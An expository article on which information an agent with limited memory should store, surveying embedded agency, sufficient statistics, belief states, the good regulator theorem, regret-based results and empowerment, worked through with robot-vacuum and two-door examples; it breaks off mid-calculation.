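# Choosing What a World Model with Limited Memory Should Keep

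## A memory smaller than the world it describes

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a thermostat or a chess program. Most agents do better if they carry some record of their surroundings, but an agent with room for only n bits (binary digits, each 0 or 1) has to choose which information to keep. To choose well, it needs a measure of how useful a piece of information is and a way of finding the best use of the n bits. Several disciplines deal with parts of this problem. Information theory covers how much a memory holds, control theory and decision theory cover what an agent can do with it, epistemology covers when stored information amounts to knowledge, and cognitive science covers how people, who forget most of what they see, make the choice.

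### Why a complete model does not fit

Many theories of rational choice leave this problem out because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, and he can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and has no room for an accurate model of it in full detail. She also can't keep a probability for every way the world might be (a belief state), as Alexei does when he is unsure. A complete model of her world would also have to include a complete model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as she is.

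Suppose the agent's memory has n bits and the rest of the world has r more. Together they have 2^(n+r) possible configurations, but the memory has only 2^n possible states. However configurations are assigned to memory states, at least one memory state must represent 2^r or more configurations. If the rest of the world had only ten bits, some memory state would have to represent at least 1,024 configurations. A related limit applies to self-observation. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* cites a proof by Breuer that every observer has distinct states that it cannot tell apart.

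The count applies to an agent that wants to tell all possible worlds apart, but the one actual world might still have a short description. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. One reader of the forum version of their argument, *Embedded World-Models*, also doubted that an exact model is always out of reach and asked which assumptions the claim rests on. Even with the exact physics on a single page, Emmy would have to run a calculation to work out where her keys are, and the calculation needs memory too. In practice she needs what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, which represent objects such as tables and chairs.

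*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Bigger computers may not close this gap, because, in Javed and Sutton's main argument, the world itself becomes more complex as computing power grows. The thesis concludes that such an agent has to decide over time what to maintain and what to forget. It presents the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues as the rival view, which is roughly that large neural networks converge on one shared model of reality. If Huh and colleagues are right, large networks may come to agree on what to keep, but they would not necessarily keep everything.

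*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a decision-maker who must learn which of N states is the true one, as both N and the available memory increase. It calls the world "small" if memory grows faster than N and "big" if it doesn't. In a small world, the best achievable performance eventually improves. In a big world, the task eventually gets harder despite the added memory, as long as no fixed amount of probability stays concentrated on a vanishing share of the states. The paper also shows that a decision-maker who ignores some states loses at least as much utility as the prior probability of those states. This is a reason to forget improbable states first, though the stakes in a rare state may be high.

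An incomplete model does not always make an agent perform worse. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without storing anything about the furniture, because it only has to respond to differences that affect its task and can ignore the rest. A second reader of *Embedded World-Models* therefore went too far in claiming that an agent whose model does not match the world one to one will act suboptimally. The reader inferred this from the Conant–Ashby theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

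### States, policies and bits

A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with four rooms is enough to fix the terms.

- A *state* is one complete way the world can be at a moment, at a chosen level of detail. Example: the robot is in the hall, the kitchen is dirty and the other rooms are clean. (A finer level of detail would list the crumbs.)
- An *action* is something the agent can do. Example: drive into the kitchen.
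- An *observation* is what the agent takes in at a moment. Example: the bumper has touched something.
- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each memory content and observation. Example: if the memory reads "kitchen dirty" and the bumper is free, drive towards the kitchen.
- A *world model* is what an agent stores that lets it predict what happens, including what its own actions would do. Example: a floor plan from which the robot can work out where a left turn leads.
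- *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Example: if exactly one of the four rooms is dirty, each with probability 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits.
- *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M). Example: a note that the dirty room is one of the two on the left brings 2 bits of uncertainty down to 1, so the note carries 1 bit.

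In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) combine most of these parts in one machine that runs inside its own world. Their example world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from the current colours of the cell and its neighbours. An agent would be a pattern on a finite patch of the grid. At each step, it receives an observation x while its memory is in state θ. It outputs an action y = π(x; θ), where π is its policy, and its memory changes to θ′ = u(x; θ), where u is the update rule. The update rule therefore determines what the agent keeps from each observation. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of internal states limits the agent's capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can never produce. A memory of n cells can be in at most 2^n states.

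An agent with n bits of memory has many more options than choosing which n facts to store. Each memory state is only a label, and the policy determines how that label is used. One bit in the vacuum cleaner could record whether the kitchen is dirty, or whether the kitchen and the hall are in the same condition, without indicating the condition of either room alone. It could also hold the instruction "turn left at the next corner". Ten bits could hold ten yes-or-no facts or identify one of 1,024 cleaning routes.

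### Why more information can be less useful

A memory of n bits can have at most n bits of mutual information with anything, but the memory that comes closest to this limit is not always the best one, because mutual information counts every bit equally, whatever the bit is about. Suppose the robot has ten bits of memory and enough battery to clean one room. One of the four rooms is dirty, each with equal probability, and a faulty lamp in the hall goes on or off at random every second. If the robot logs the lamp for ten seconds, its memory has 10 bits of mutual information with the world, the most it could have, but it picks the right room only one time in four. Storing the number of the dirty room gives only 2 bits, but lets the robot pick the right room every time.

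The form of the information matters as well. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) looked for a physical definition of what it means for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system, such as a shipping container full of animals and machines. Mutual information was an early candidate, but it was too broad. Light from the Earth leaves microscopic traces in an orbiting rock, so the rock steadily gains mutual information with human affairs, and Flint did not want to say that the rock knew about them.

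Flint next counted only information in a stable digital form, like the zeros and ones in a computer. That excludes the rock but not the harder case of a camera that stores every frame. A computer that builds a map from the same frames and then deletes them has no more mutual information with its surroundings than the camera has, and probably less. In general, when an agent computes a model M from data D alone, the data-processing inequality guarantees that I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D) for any feature W of the world. By this measure, thinking about evidence can never add to an agent's knowledge and may reduce it.

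In a comment on the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Chloe Thompson attributed the difference between a road map and a heap of sensor readings to the work needed to extract an answer. Both may settle where a left turn leads, but it takes a longer procedure to find out from readings collected by a go-kart driving around the area. Thompson proposed measuring this work by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, but withdrew the idea because a program's length doesn't determine how much time and memory it needs to run. An agent with n bits is short of running memory, so it couldn't use a log that yields a perfect map only after an hour's computation in a large workspace.

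In the same discussion, a commenter named duck_master defended mutual information, arguing that the rock does hold knowledge because anyone who examined it closely enough for long enough could learn about human affairs from it. Flint replied that the point was to find out what a machine could act on. If a robot vacuum had worked out a model of human psychology, that would be a reason to consider switching it off. A vacuum that had only stored videos of people would be less of a worry, even if the videos contained all the data needed for such a model. duck_master then allowed for a separate notion of "actionable" knowledge, and gave an example of knowledge that isn't actionable. In the example, a computer keeps only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, which are scrambled digests that nobody can feasibly reverse. By then the two were disagreeing mostly about the word "knowledge", which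 hardly matters for choosing what to keep in memory. The memory should hold information in a form ready for action, which is what Flint was after.

Flint also tried to define knowledge by the actions it causes, but abandoned that definition after considering a ship that sinks after its crew has charted a coastline but before anyone has used the chart. The example is an objection to counting only the information an agent has used, but not to counting what the agent could do with the information, as measures such as empowerment do (the largest amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations).

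How useful a chart is to an agent depends on where the agent wants to go. *Could we try like an 'agent relative' definition of knowledge accumulation?*, a comment on the series, imagines a helmsman on the far side of the world who has no use for a chart of this coast, however readable it is. Commenting on Flint's opening post, Chris Leong argued more generally that the importance of different facts varies wildly with context and goal, and that a definition of knowledge that leaves goals out is unlikely to be neat. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but said that an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, in a code any intelligent species could crack, seems to differ objectively from an ordinary rock. A random string and a statement of the laws of physics may both resist compression, but only the laws give their reader power over the environment.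 Leong and Flint did not settle whether some information is useful for nearly any goal, or whether information becomes useful only once somebody has said which states matter.

### The two-door example

We can try rival measures of usefulness by hand in a small invented world. An agent stands in a corridor with two doors. Door 1 leads to eight rooms and door 2 to two. Each door has a one-bit code, X1 for door 1 and X2 for door 2. The agent has one attempt at each door and sees whether it opens. If the code is wrong, the door stays shut. A third bit, X3, is the colour of the corridor, 0 for white and 1 for grey. The three bits are independent and fair, so each of the eight combinations has probability 1/8, and their joint entropy is 3 bits.

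The agent first learns X1, X2 and X3, then keeps one bit (n = 1) and forgets the rest. Someone then names one of the ten rooms, and the agent must try to reach it. The agent chooses what to keep before it knows which room that will be, and the set-up so far does not specify how often each room comes up.

A deterministic rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight combinations, so the agent has 2^8 = 256 rules to choose from. Three of them copy X1, X2 or X3, three more copy one of these bits with 0 and 1 swapped, and two ignore the bits and always store the same digit. The remaining 248 combine the bits, for instance by storing 1 when X1 and X2 are equal. Mutual information is little help in choosing among the rules, because all 70 rules that assign 1 to exactly four of the eight combinations store a full bit about the world. These include both the rule that stores the code to eight rooms and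 the rule that stores the colour of the corridor.

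## What can be forgotten at no cost, and what cannot

An agent can often discard most of what it has observed without loss. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads. The full record takes 100 bits, but the number of heads has only 101 possible values, so it fits in seven bits. The count gives just as good an estimate as the full record, because the order of heads and tails adds no information about how often the coin lands heads.

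The number of heads is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to a given question. If h is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and f(h) is the summary, then the summary is sufficient for a question Q if p(Q | f(h)) = p(Q | h) for every history h. Equivalently, the data-processing inequality I(Q; f(H)) ≤ I(Q; H) becomes an equality. A summary can be sufficient for one question and not for another. For example, the number of heads is not sufficient for the question of whether the third toss landed heads.

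### Belief states

An agent that has to act mostly needs to know about the present and the future. If it can observe the complete state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action, the current state is a sufficient statistic and the agent can forget everything earlier. A chess player who takes over someone else's game needs the position on the board and can ignore the moves that led to it, except where a few rules about castling and repetition depend on them.

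Most agents see only part of the state. The standard remedy, which *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes, is to keep a belief state: b(s) = p(s | h), the probability of each hidden state s given the history h. The agent can keep its belief current without going back to the history. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, give the update after an action a and a new observation o as

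b′(s′) = p(o | s′) · Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z.

The sum applies the effects of the action to the old belief. The factor p(o | s′) then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner assigns a probability of 0.5 to the kitchen being dirty. It waits a minute, during which a clean kitchen becomes dirty with probability 0.1 and a dirty one stays dirty, so the probability rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Its dust sensor, which is right four times in five, then reports dirt. Multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of that reading gives 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 for dirty and 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 for clean. These add up to Z = 0.53, so the new probability of dirty is 0.44/0.53, or about 0.83. The robot can now delete the reading, because the only number its next update needs from the past is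 0.83, however long it has been running.

Belief states can still be very large. With four rooms that are each clean or dirty, the robot needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination. With twenty rooms it needs more than a million, unless it can treat the rooms as independent. It also has to store the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and p(o | s′) used in the formula, which are part of its world model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* therefore treats the memories of real systems, such as recurrent networks and external stores, as approximations to a belief state under limits on capacity and data.

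### Reconstructing, predicting and acting

A belief state is sufficient for predicting and acting, but it may hold far more than acting requires. For example, someone might tell the robot which of the four rooms is dirty, and the robot might then stand still in the hall for an hour. During that hour, the faulty hall lamp goes on or off at random every second, and a string of fairy lights repeats an arbitrary pattern of ten flashes, one per second.

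The robot needs 3,612 bits to reconstruct the past: 3,600 for the lamp, 10 for the fairy lights and 2 for the dirty room. It needs only 12 bits to predict whatever it might observe next, because the lamp's record doesn't help predict what the lamp will do and can be dropped. It needs only the 2 bits for the dirty room to act well, which here means cleaning that room.

Each of these tasks comes with its own rule for when two histories may share a memory state:

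- For reconstructing the past, they may never share one.
- For predicting, they may share one if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future actions.
- For acting well, they may share one if a single way of continuing is good enough after both, whatever goal the agent might receive.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, make the rule for acting more precise. Their agent cannot observe which of several possible worlds it is in. Two worlds are *control-equivalent* if, for every goal and in every state, the same actions come within a small tolerance of the best achievable value in both. The agent has no reason to tell such worlds apart, even if they behave differently in other ways.

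Worlds that are not control-equivalent can also share a memory state, as long as some action is good in all of them. As a result, the smallest memory for acting may not be unique. Suppose actions a and b are good in world 1, b and c in world 2, and a and c in world 3. Any two of the worlds have a good action in common, but no action is good in all three. The agent therefore needs two memory states, but it can merge any two of the worlds, and the problem gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

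### What an agent could ever notice

There is a definite answer to what a model can forget without predicting any worse, and Rosas and colleagues derive it in *AI in a vat* from a practical problem. Engineers may want to test an AI agent in a simulated world before they release it, but detailed simulations take a lot of computation. The title alludes to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives such convincing signals from a computer that it cannot tell it has no body. An agent in a simulation likewise has contact with its world only through the actions it sends out and the outcomes it receives, so a simulation for a simple robot can leave out quantum effects and distant continents.

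Rosas and colleagues define the agent's *interface* as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. Any hidden process that produces that interface counts as a world model. At least one always exists, because a model can store the entire history. Rosas and colleagues compare that model to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget.

*Bisimulation* shrinks a model by merging states that behave alike. Two states may merge if, for every action, they give the same probabilities for the next outcome and the same probabilities of moving into each merged group. For example, three crumbs by the fridge and five under the table are different states of a kitchen, but a cleaning robot's model can treat them as one if the dust sensor responds to both in the same way and one pass of the brush clears either.

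Merging does not always produce the smallest model. Two models of the same interface can shrink to different end points, neither of which allows any further merging. Some redundancy may remain because one state's behaviour is a weighted combination of other states' behaviour without matching any of them. Rosas and colleagues show that allowing negative "probabilities" always makes it possible to remove this redundancy from a model with finitely many states. But nobody can run such a model step by step, since there is no way to draw a state with probability −0.2.

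The difficulty disappears for models that contain only information from the past, which are the only ones an agent could compute as it goes along. Histories can be grouped so that two belong together if they give the same predictions under all future actions. These groups are the memory states of what Rosas and colleagues call the *ε-transducer*. They prove that merging states reduces every model that contains only past information to the ε-transducer, so the smallest memory for prediction is unique up to relabelling. Belief states reduce to it too. If two different beliefs about where the crumbs are give the same predictions for everything the robot can sense, the robot loses nothing by merging them.

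Because this memory has to work for every agent with the same inputs and outputs, it doesn't depend on any particular agent's goal. In the two-door example, it would include the colour of the corridor along with both door codes, since the agent could look at the walls again. But it may omit facts that have no bearing on the future, which an investigator may need to trace a bad outcome to its cause. Rosas and colleagues treat this as a separate design problem. They also consider only exact reductions. If the ε-transducer has more than 2^n states, an agent with n bits of memory must lose some information, and they leave lossy compression to future work.

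### The good regulator theorem and its repair

A summary can be sufficient without being necessary, because a cruder one might do just as well. Several theorems are therefore meant to show that a competent agent must keep certain information. The oldest is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, from 1970.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in state S, a regulator chooses R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is "good" if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. They prove that if a good regulator has no needless randomness, R is a deterministic function of S. If a regulator sometimes brought about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always bringing about whichever is more common overall, so it wouldn't be good. Under a good regulator, then, each state leads to a single outcome. If several choices of R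 produce that outcome, the regulator can settle on one of them.

Conant and Ashby's title says that every good regulator "must be a model of that system", but they prove much less. For example, suppose a cellar stays at 4 degrees unless somebody heats it. A controller that never turns on the heating makes the temperature perfectly predictable, so it counts as a good regulator however cold the cellar is. It also counts as a model of the cellar, because its output is constant and a constant is technically a function of the state. The proof also gives the regulator direct access to S, so it has nothing to infer or remember. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that there were other measures of success, so the cellar example doesn't reveal a mistake in their mathematics. But the theorem is too weak to support what a reader of *Embedded World-Models* concluded from it about agents with imperfect models.

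John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, repaired the theorem by giving the regulator something to remember. His regulator receives information in two rounds. It first sees X, which is evidence about the state S, and keeps a memory M of it. It then sees Y, which determines the "game" it has to play, and chooses R on the basis of M and Y. Wentworth makes the following assumptions:

- The regulator maximises expected utility, and for simplicity there is only one best strategy.
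- M contains as little information as possible without any loss of performance.
- The games are varied enough that, whenever two values of X lead to different beliefs about S, at least one game has a different best response under each belief.

Under these assumptions, M corresponds one to one to the probability distribution p(S | X), which is the regulator's belief state. The smallest memory merges values of X that lead to the same belief, because the regulator then faces the same decision problem and has the same best strategy. It must distinguish any two values that lead to different beliefs, because some game requires different responses to them.

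The one-to-one correspondence depends mostly on the assumption that the games are varied enough, as the two-door example shows. In that example, X consists of three bits, X1, X2 and X3, and Y is the name of the room. No room requires the agent to know the corridor's colour, so the assumption fails, and the smallest lossless memory holds only the two codes rather than the full belief state. If someone could also ask the agent for the corridor's colour, it would need all three bits. Even when the assumption holds, the correspondence is fairly weak, because each memory state is only a label that the policy has to use correctly.

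### Agents that reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, replace Wentworth's abstract games with goals in a world that has finitely many states. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time.

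The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall, or a choice between two such sequences. Let d be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The agent follows a policy with no randomness, and for every goal up to depth d its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only this agent's policy can work out the probability P of every transition with an error of at most

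√(2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when d is 101 and about 0.007 when d is 10,001.

The observer extracts the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals for 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches at around 70, which reveals the probability. The observer can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state.

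This works only if the goals extend over many steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on its next step, an observer can recover nothing useful from it about the transition probabilities. The bound is also loose for rare events. With d = 101, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.001, it allows an error of nearly 0.005, about five times the true probability. A robot could therefore meet the standard without learning that a door jams once in a thousand pushes, even if that jam would trap it for good.

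*General agents need world models* does not cover agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents, though the estimate of the transition probabilities is less accurate when they act at random. It also describes a case in which the result fails completely, where every state produces the same observation. The best policy then does not depend on the transition probabilities, so they cannot be inferred from it.

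These theorems show that the information is in the agent's policy as a whole. It might be in fixed wiring that the agent can't erase, so the theorems set a minimum for a memory budget only if the budget has to cover the policy as well. In that case, no finite budget is enough for goals of every depth. The agent has to know each probability more precisely as goals get deeper, with the error roughly halving each time the depth quadruples. An agent with n bits can hold at most 2^n different sets of probabilities, so beyond some depth it must fall short in some worlds.

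### What low regret forces an agent to remember

Richens and colleagues require an agent to be competent on every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average *regret* over a set of tests. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. The agent may act at random and may see only part of the state.

In each test, the agent bets for or against observing a certain event after a sequence of actions, such as the bumper touching something after two left turns, and then the actions are carried out. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.9 and the agent bets against it with probability w. Its success rate is 0.9 − 0.8w and the best possible rate is 0.9, so its regret, as a fraction of the best rate, is about 0.89w. If its average regret on such tests is 0.05, it picks the wrong side less than 6% of the time. Tests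 that are close to a coin flip reveal little, because betting on the wrong side barely lowers the success rate.

Nayebi uses the bets to show which histories an agent must distinguish to keep its regret low. Two histories can end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. The event has a probability of at least 1/2 + γ after one and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. An agent whose memory merges them must bet the same way after both, so if it picks the wrong side with probability w after one, it does so with probability 1 − w after the other. Its regret, averaged over the two, is therefore at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ), which is about 0.44 for γ = 0.4. Multiplying this by how often the tests expose such a merger gives a minimum for the agent's overall regret. An agent whose regret is below this minimum must distinguish some of these histories.

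Nayebi describes such a memory as "belief-like", but it can hold much less than a belief state. To win an even bet, the agent needs to know only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two worlds that have different probabilities but the same correct bets, so they can't be distinguished by any series of even bets. If the agent also has to choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds, its choices reveal the probabilities. With K lotteries at evenly spaced odds, the average squared error is at most twice the regret plus 1/(4K²). An agent with no regret on ten lotteries must have the probabilities right to within about 0.05 on average.

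These bets also don't require an agent to remember what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi compares two worlds in which an agent has two possible actions. In the first, a hidden coin flip alone decides the next state. In the second, changing the action reverses the coin's effect. In both worlds, either action leads to either result with probability one half, so the worlds differ only in what would have happened under the other action. An agent can predict just as well without keeping that information, although someone who wanted to assign blame afterwards might need it.

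Under further conditions, Nayebi shows that two agents with vanishing regret and no unnecessary distinctions have the same memory up to relabelling. This offers some support for the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, but only for agents that face the same tests. If one robot has to find dirt and another has to predict fairy lights, the theorem gives no reason to expect their memories to agree.

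Yamin and colleagues prove a related theorem and illustrate it in a small simulation. Suppose two hidden worlds look the same at a state that any near-optimal policy is likely to reach, and every good action there in one world is bad in the other. An agent with the same memory at that state in both worlds acts the same way, so it fails in at least one. An agent whose regret is small enough in both worlds must therefore have a different memory at that state in each.

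In the ForkWorld simulation, a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and its goal, which is the end of one of the arms. The up and down controls work normally in one version and are swapped in the other, and nothing in the corridor reveals which version the agent is in. The right choice therefore depends on a single hidden bit, and an agent without that bit succeeds half the time.

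Yamin and colleagues trained each kind of agent eight times. A simple network that received the hidden bit always succeeded. Without the bit, a network that could see a short window of its recent steps succeeded 88% of the time, two recurrent networks 75% and 78%, and a network with no memory 19%. The researchers then tried to read the hidden bit from the networks' internal activity. When the agent first reached the fork, their readings were no better than chance. After it had tried an arm and come back, the readings were right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory and 50% for the one without.

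The success rates are less informative than these readings. The network without memory did worse than guessing because it often dithered at the fork, so its 19% reflects a training failure as well as missing information. A recurrent network that received the hidden bit directly still reached only 78%, so the other recurrent networks' failures don't show that they forgot anything. No agent in ForkWorld can strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because it would have to act almost as well on its first arrival as an agent that already knew how the controls worked.

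### The information in an optimal policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) examines how much an agent's behaviour reveals about the world when the agent has only one goal. The result is usually written n log m, for n states and m actions, but n already stands for bits of memory here, so let N be the number of states. The agent sees the full state and follows a fixed policy without memory or randomness, so its policy is a table with one action for each state, and there are m^N possible tables. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a non-constant function of the state.

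Harwood and colleagues represent an observer's initial ignorance of the transition probabilities by a uniform distribution over all possible worlds. They prove that learning which table is optimal gives this observer exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the world.

The proof divides the possible worlds into equal shares, one for each table. Almost every world has a single best table, because an exact tie requires a coincidence among the transition probabilities. The shares are equal because swapping the effects of the best table's actions with those of another table's actions makes the other table best. Learning the best table therefore narrows the possibilities to one of m^N equal shares, which provides log₂(m^N) = N log₂ m bits of information. For 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits. A full description of the same world would need nearly four million independent transition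 probabilities.

Writing down the table also takes N log₂ m bits, at log₂ m bits per entry. The theorem shows that, under these assumptions, no entry is redundant. The table still isn't a world model, since it may contain the instruction to turn left in the hall without any prediction of what would happen after a right turn.

The result implies that an agent that has to learn its table and store it in n bits can act optimally in at most a fraction 2^n/m^N of worlds. This is because n bits can represent at most 2^n different tables, and each table is optimal in only one of the m^N worlds. If the agent needs 2,000 bits but has 1,999, it can act optimally in at most half of the worlds.

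The agent may still do well in the other half, because one wrong entry in its table, for a state it seldom visits, may barely affect its performance. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies to future work. Their result also depends on a distribution over worlds that treats all actions alike, so the best action in one state gives no information about the best action in another. Real flats have regularities, so a rule such as "don't drive into walls" could settle many entries at once, and a real robot might need far fewer bits.

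### When the memory is still too small

The theorems identify distinctions that an agent must keep to succeed at a given set of goals, games or tests. The two-door example shows why this is not enough to choose what a small memory should keep. If the agent might have to reach any of the ten rooms, it needs two bits, one for each code. With only one bit, at least one memory state must cover two or more combinations of X1 and X2, and for some room the agent will enter the wrong code in one of them. All 256 one-bit rules therefore fail in some case, and the theorems do not rank the rule that copies X1 above the rule that copies X2, or even above the rule that copies the colour.

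Nayebi's bound comes closest to a ranking, because it weights the damage from each merger by how often the tests expose it. Someone has to supply those frequencies, such as how often each room comes up in the two-door example. The bound is only a minimum loss, so a rule with a lower bound could still lose more than one with a higher bound. To choose between X1 and X2, the agent needs an estimate of what it could still achieve with each.

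## Measuring usefulness by the states an agent can reach

An agent often has to fill its memory before it knows its goal, as in the two-door example. The agent can still judge how useful a fact is by whether remembering it would let the agent reach more states, or reach them more reliably.

### Three measures of reach

The simplest measure is the number of states an agent can reach with certainty, which we will call its *guaranteed reach*. In control theory, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) set a similarly strict standard in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They call a system perfectly controllable from a starting state if, for every final state, some control action leads there with probability 1. But guaranteed reach ignores states the agent can reach with near-certainty. A robot vacuum cleaner that can aim for either of two rooms but ends up in the wrong one 10%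 of the time has a guaranteed reach of zero.

*Random-target success* is the probability that the agent reaches a target that someone picks at random. If p(t) is the probability that the target is t, then

W = Σ_t p(t) · max_π P(policy π reaches t).

The maximum is inside the sum because the agent learns the target before it acts, so it can use a different policy for each one. The robot that sometimes takes the wrong turn scores 0.9. This measure is a simple case of what AI researchers call power, which *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes as the potential to achieve the best average outcome across many reward functions. Here, each reward function is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else.

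*Empowerment* comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a measure of success that would suit any organism or robot without a designer having to specify a task, and they noticed that animals, people and players of board games all tend to seek positions with many options. They treat the world as a communication channel, with the agent at both ends. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it through its sensors. If A is a sequence of actions and O is the observation that follows it, then

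E = max over p(a) of I(A; O).

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions from which the agent could pick its actions, and information theorists call it the channel capacity. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do, even if it never does it. If an agent has a hundred different actions but observes the same thing after each of them, its empowerment is zero.

An agent that can reliably choose among N outcomes, and can tell them apart, has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. The mutual information between its actions A and its observation O is H(O) − H(O | A). When outcomes are reliable, the action determines the observation, so H(O | A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(O). This entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when the N outcomes are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by choosing uniformly at random among N action sequences, one for each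 outcome. For example, a robot that can reliably drive to any of four rooms, and can tell them apart, has 2 bits of empowerment.

Noise lowers empowerment. The robot with two rooms would have 1 bit if it never took a wrong turn. With one wrong turn in ten, each choice of action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so its empowerment is 0.53 bits. For more complicated noise, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which typically starts with equal probabilities for all actions, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average.

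Klyubin and colleagues first tried empowerment on grids. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps. For five steps, that is 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. In a 10-by-10 maze, empowerment over one step ranges from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or leave, to 2.32 bits in a cell with no walls. Over ten steps, it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the cells with the highest values tend to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze.

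### What a stored fact is worth

These examples use empowerment to compare places, but empowerment can also measure what an agent gains by knowing something. In the ForkWorld simulation, the up and down controls may be swapped. An agent that doesn't know whether they are swapped ends up in the upper arm half the time, whichever button it commits to, so its empowerment over the two arms is zero. If it knows, it can choose either arm, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

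Salge and colleagues give the general rule. On average, an agent that knows something about the starting state has at least as much empowerment as one that knows nothing about it, and at most as much as one that knows it completely. The reason is that an agent can always ignore what it knows. Suppose that without a fact F, it would pick its actions from some distribution p*(a). If it learns F and still uses p*(a), its actions are independent of F, and

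I(A; O | F) = I(A; O, F) ≥ I(A; O).

The inequality holds because someone who sees both the outcome and the fact can infer at least as much about the action as someone who sees only the outcome. The agent may then do better by using a different distribution for each value of F.

The rule is about averages, so a single observation can still lower an agent's empowerment. A robot that finds its battery flat has an empowerment of zero, less than it would have calculated before checking. On other days it finds the battery charged, and its average empowerment over all days is no lower than the value it would have calculated before checking.

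The worth of a stored fact F is therefore E(M, F) − E(M), where M is whatever else the memory holds. This difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore a useless fact. The same subtraction works for guaranteed reach and random-target success, for the same reason. Salge and colleagues also describe a "minimal optimal context", the lowest-entropy knowledge that still gives the agent its full average empowerment. In the two-door example, this is the pair of codes X1 and X2, which doesn't fit into one bit, so the agent has to compare the facts one by one.

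The result of the comparison depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. *Convergence Towards World-Models* shows why with a network of variables, in which each variable's next value depends on a few others. To set a variable one step away, the agent needs to know what else influences it. If the target is two steps away, the agent also needs to know what influences the variable in between and what affects the target's other influences. Some of these influences may cancel out, but in general the list grows with distance, so a fact about a distant part of the world may become essential only when the agent looks many steps ahead.

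Whether a stored fact is useful also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If the agent in the two-door example had two attempts at each door, it could try 0 and then 1, and would have no reason to remember either code. Most calculations of empowerment fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, though Salge and colleagues mention an example by Capdepuy in which an agent gains empowerment by reacting to what it sees.

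### The two-door example with a random target

Suppose that each of the ten rooms is equally likely to be the target. The target is then behind door 1 with probability 0.8 and behind door 2 with probability 0.2. An agent that knows a door's code always gets in, and an agent that doesn't know it guesses right half the time. Its random-target success is therefore:

- with no memory, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5;
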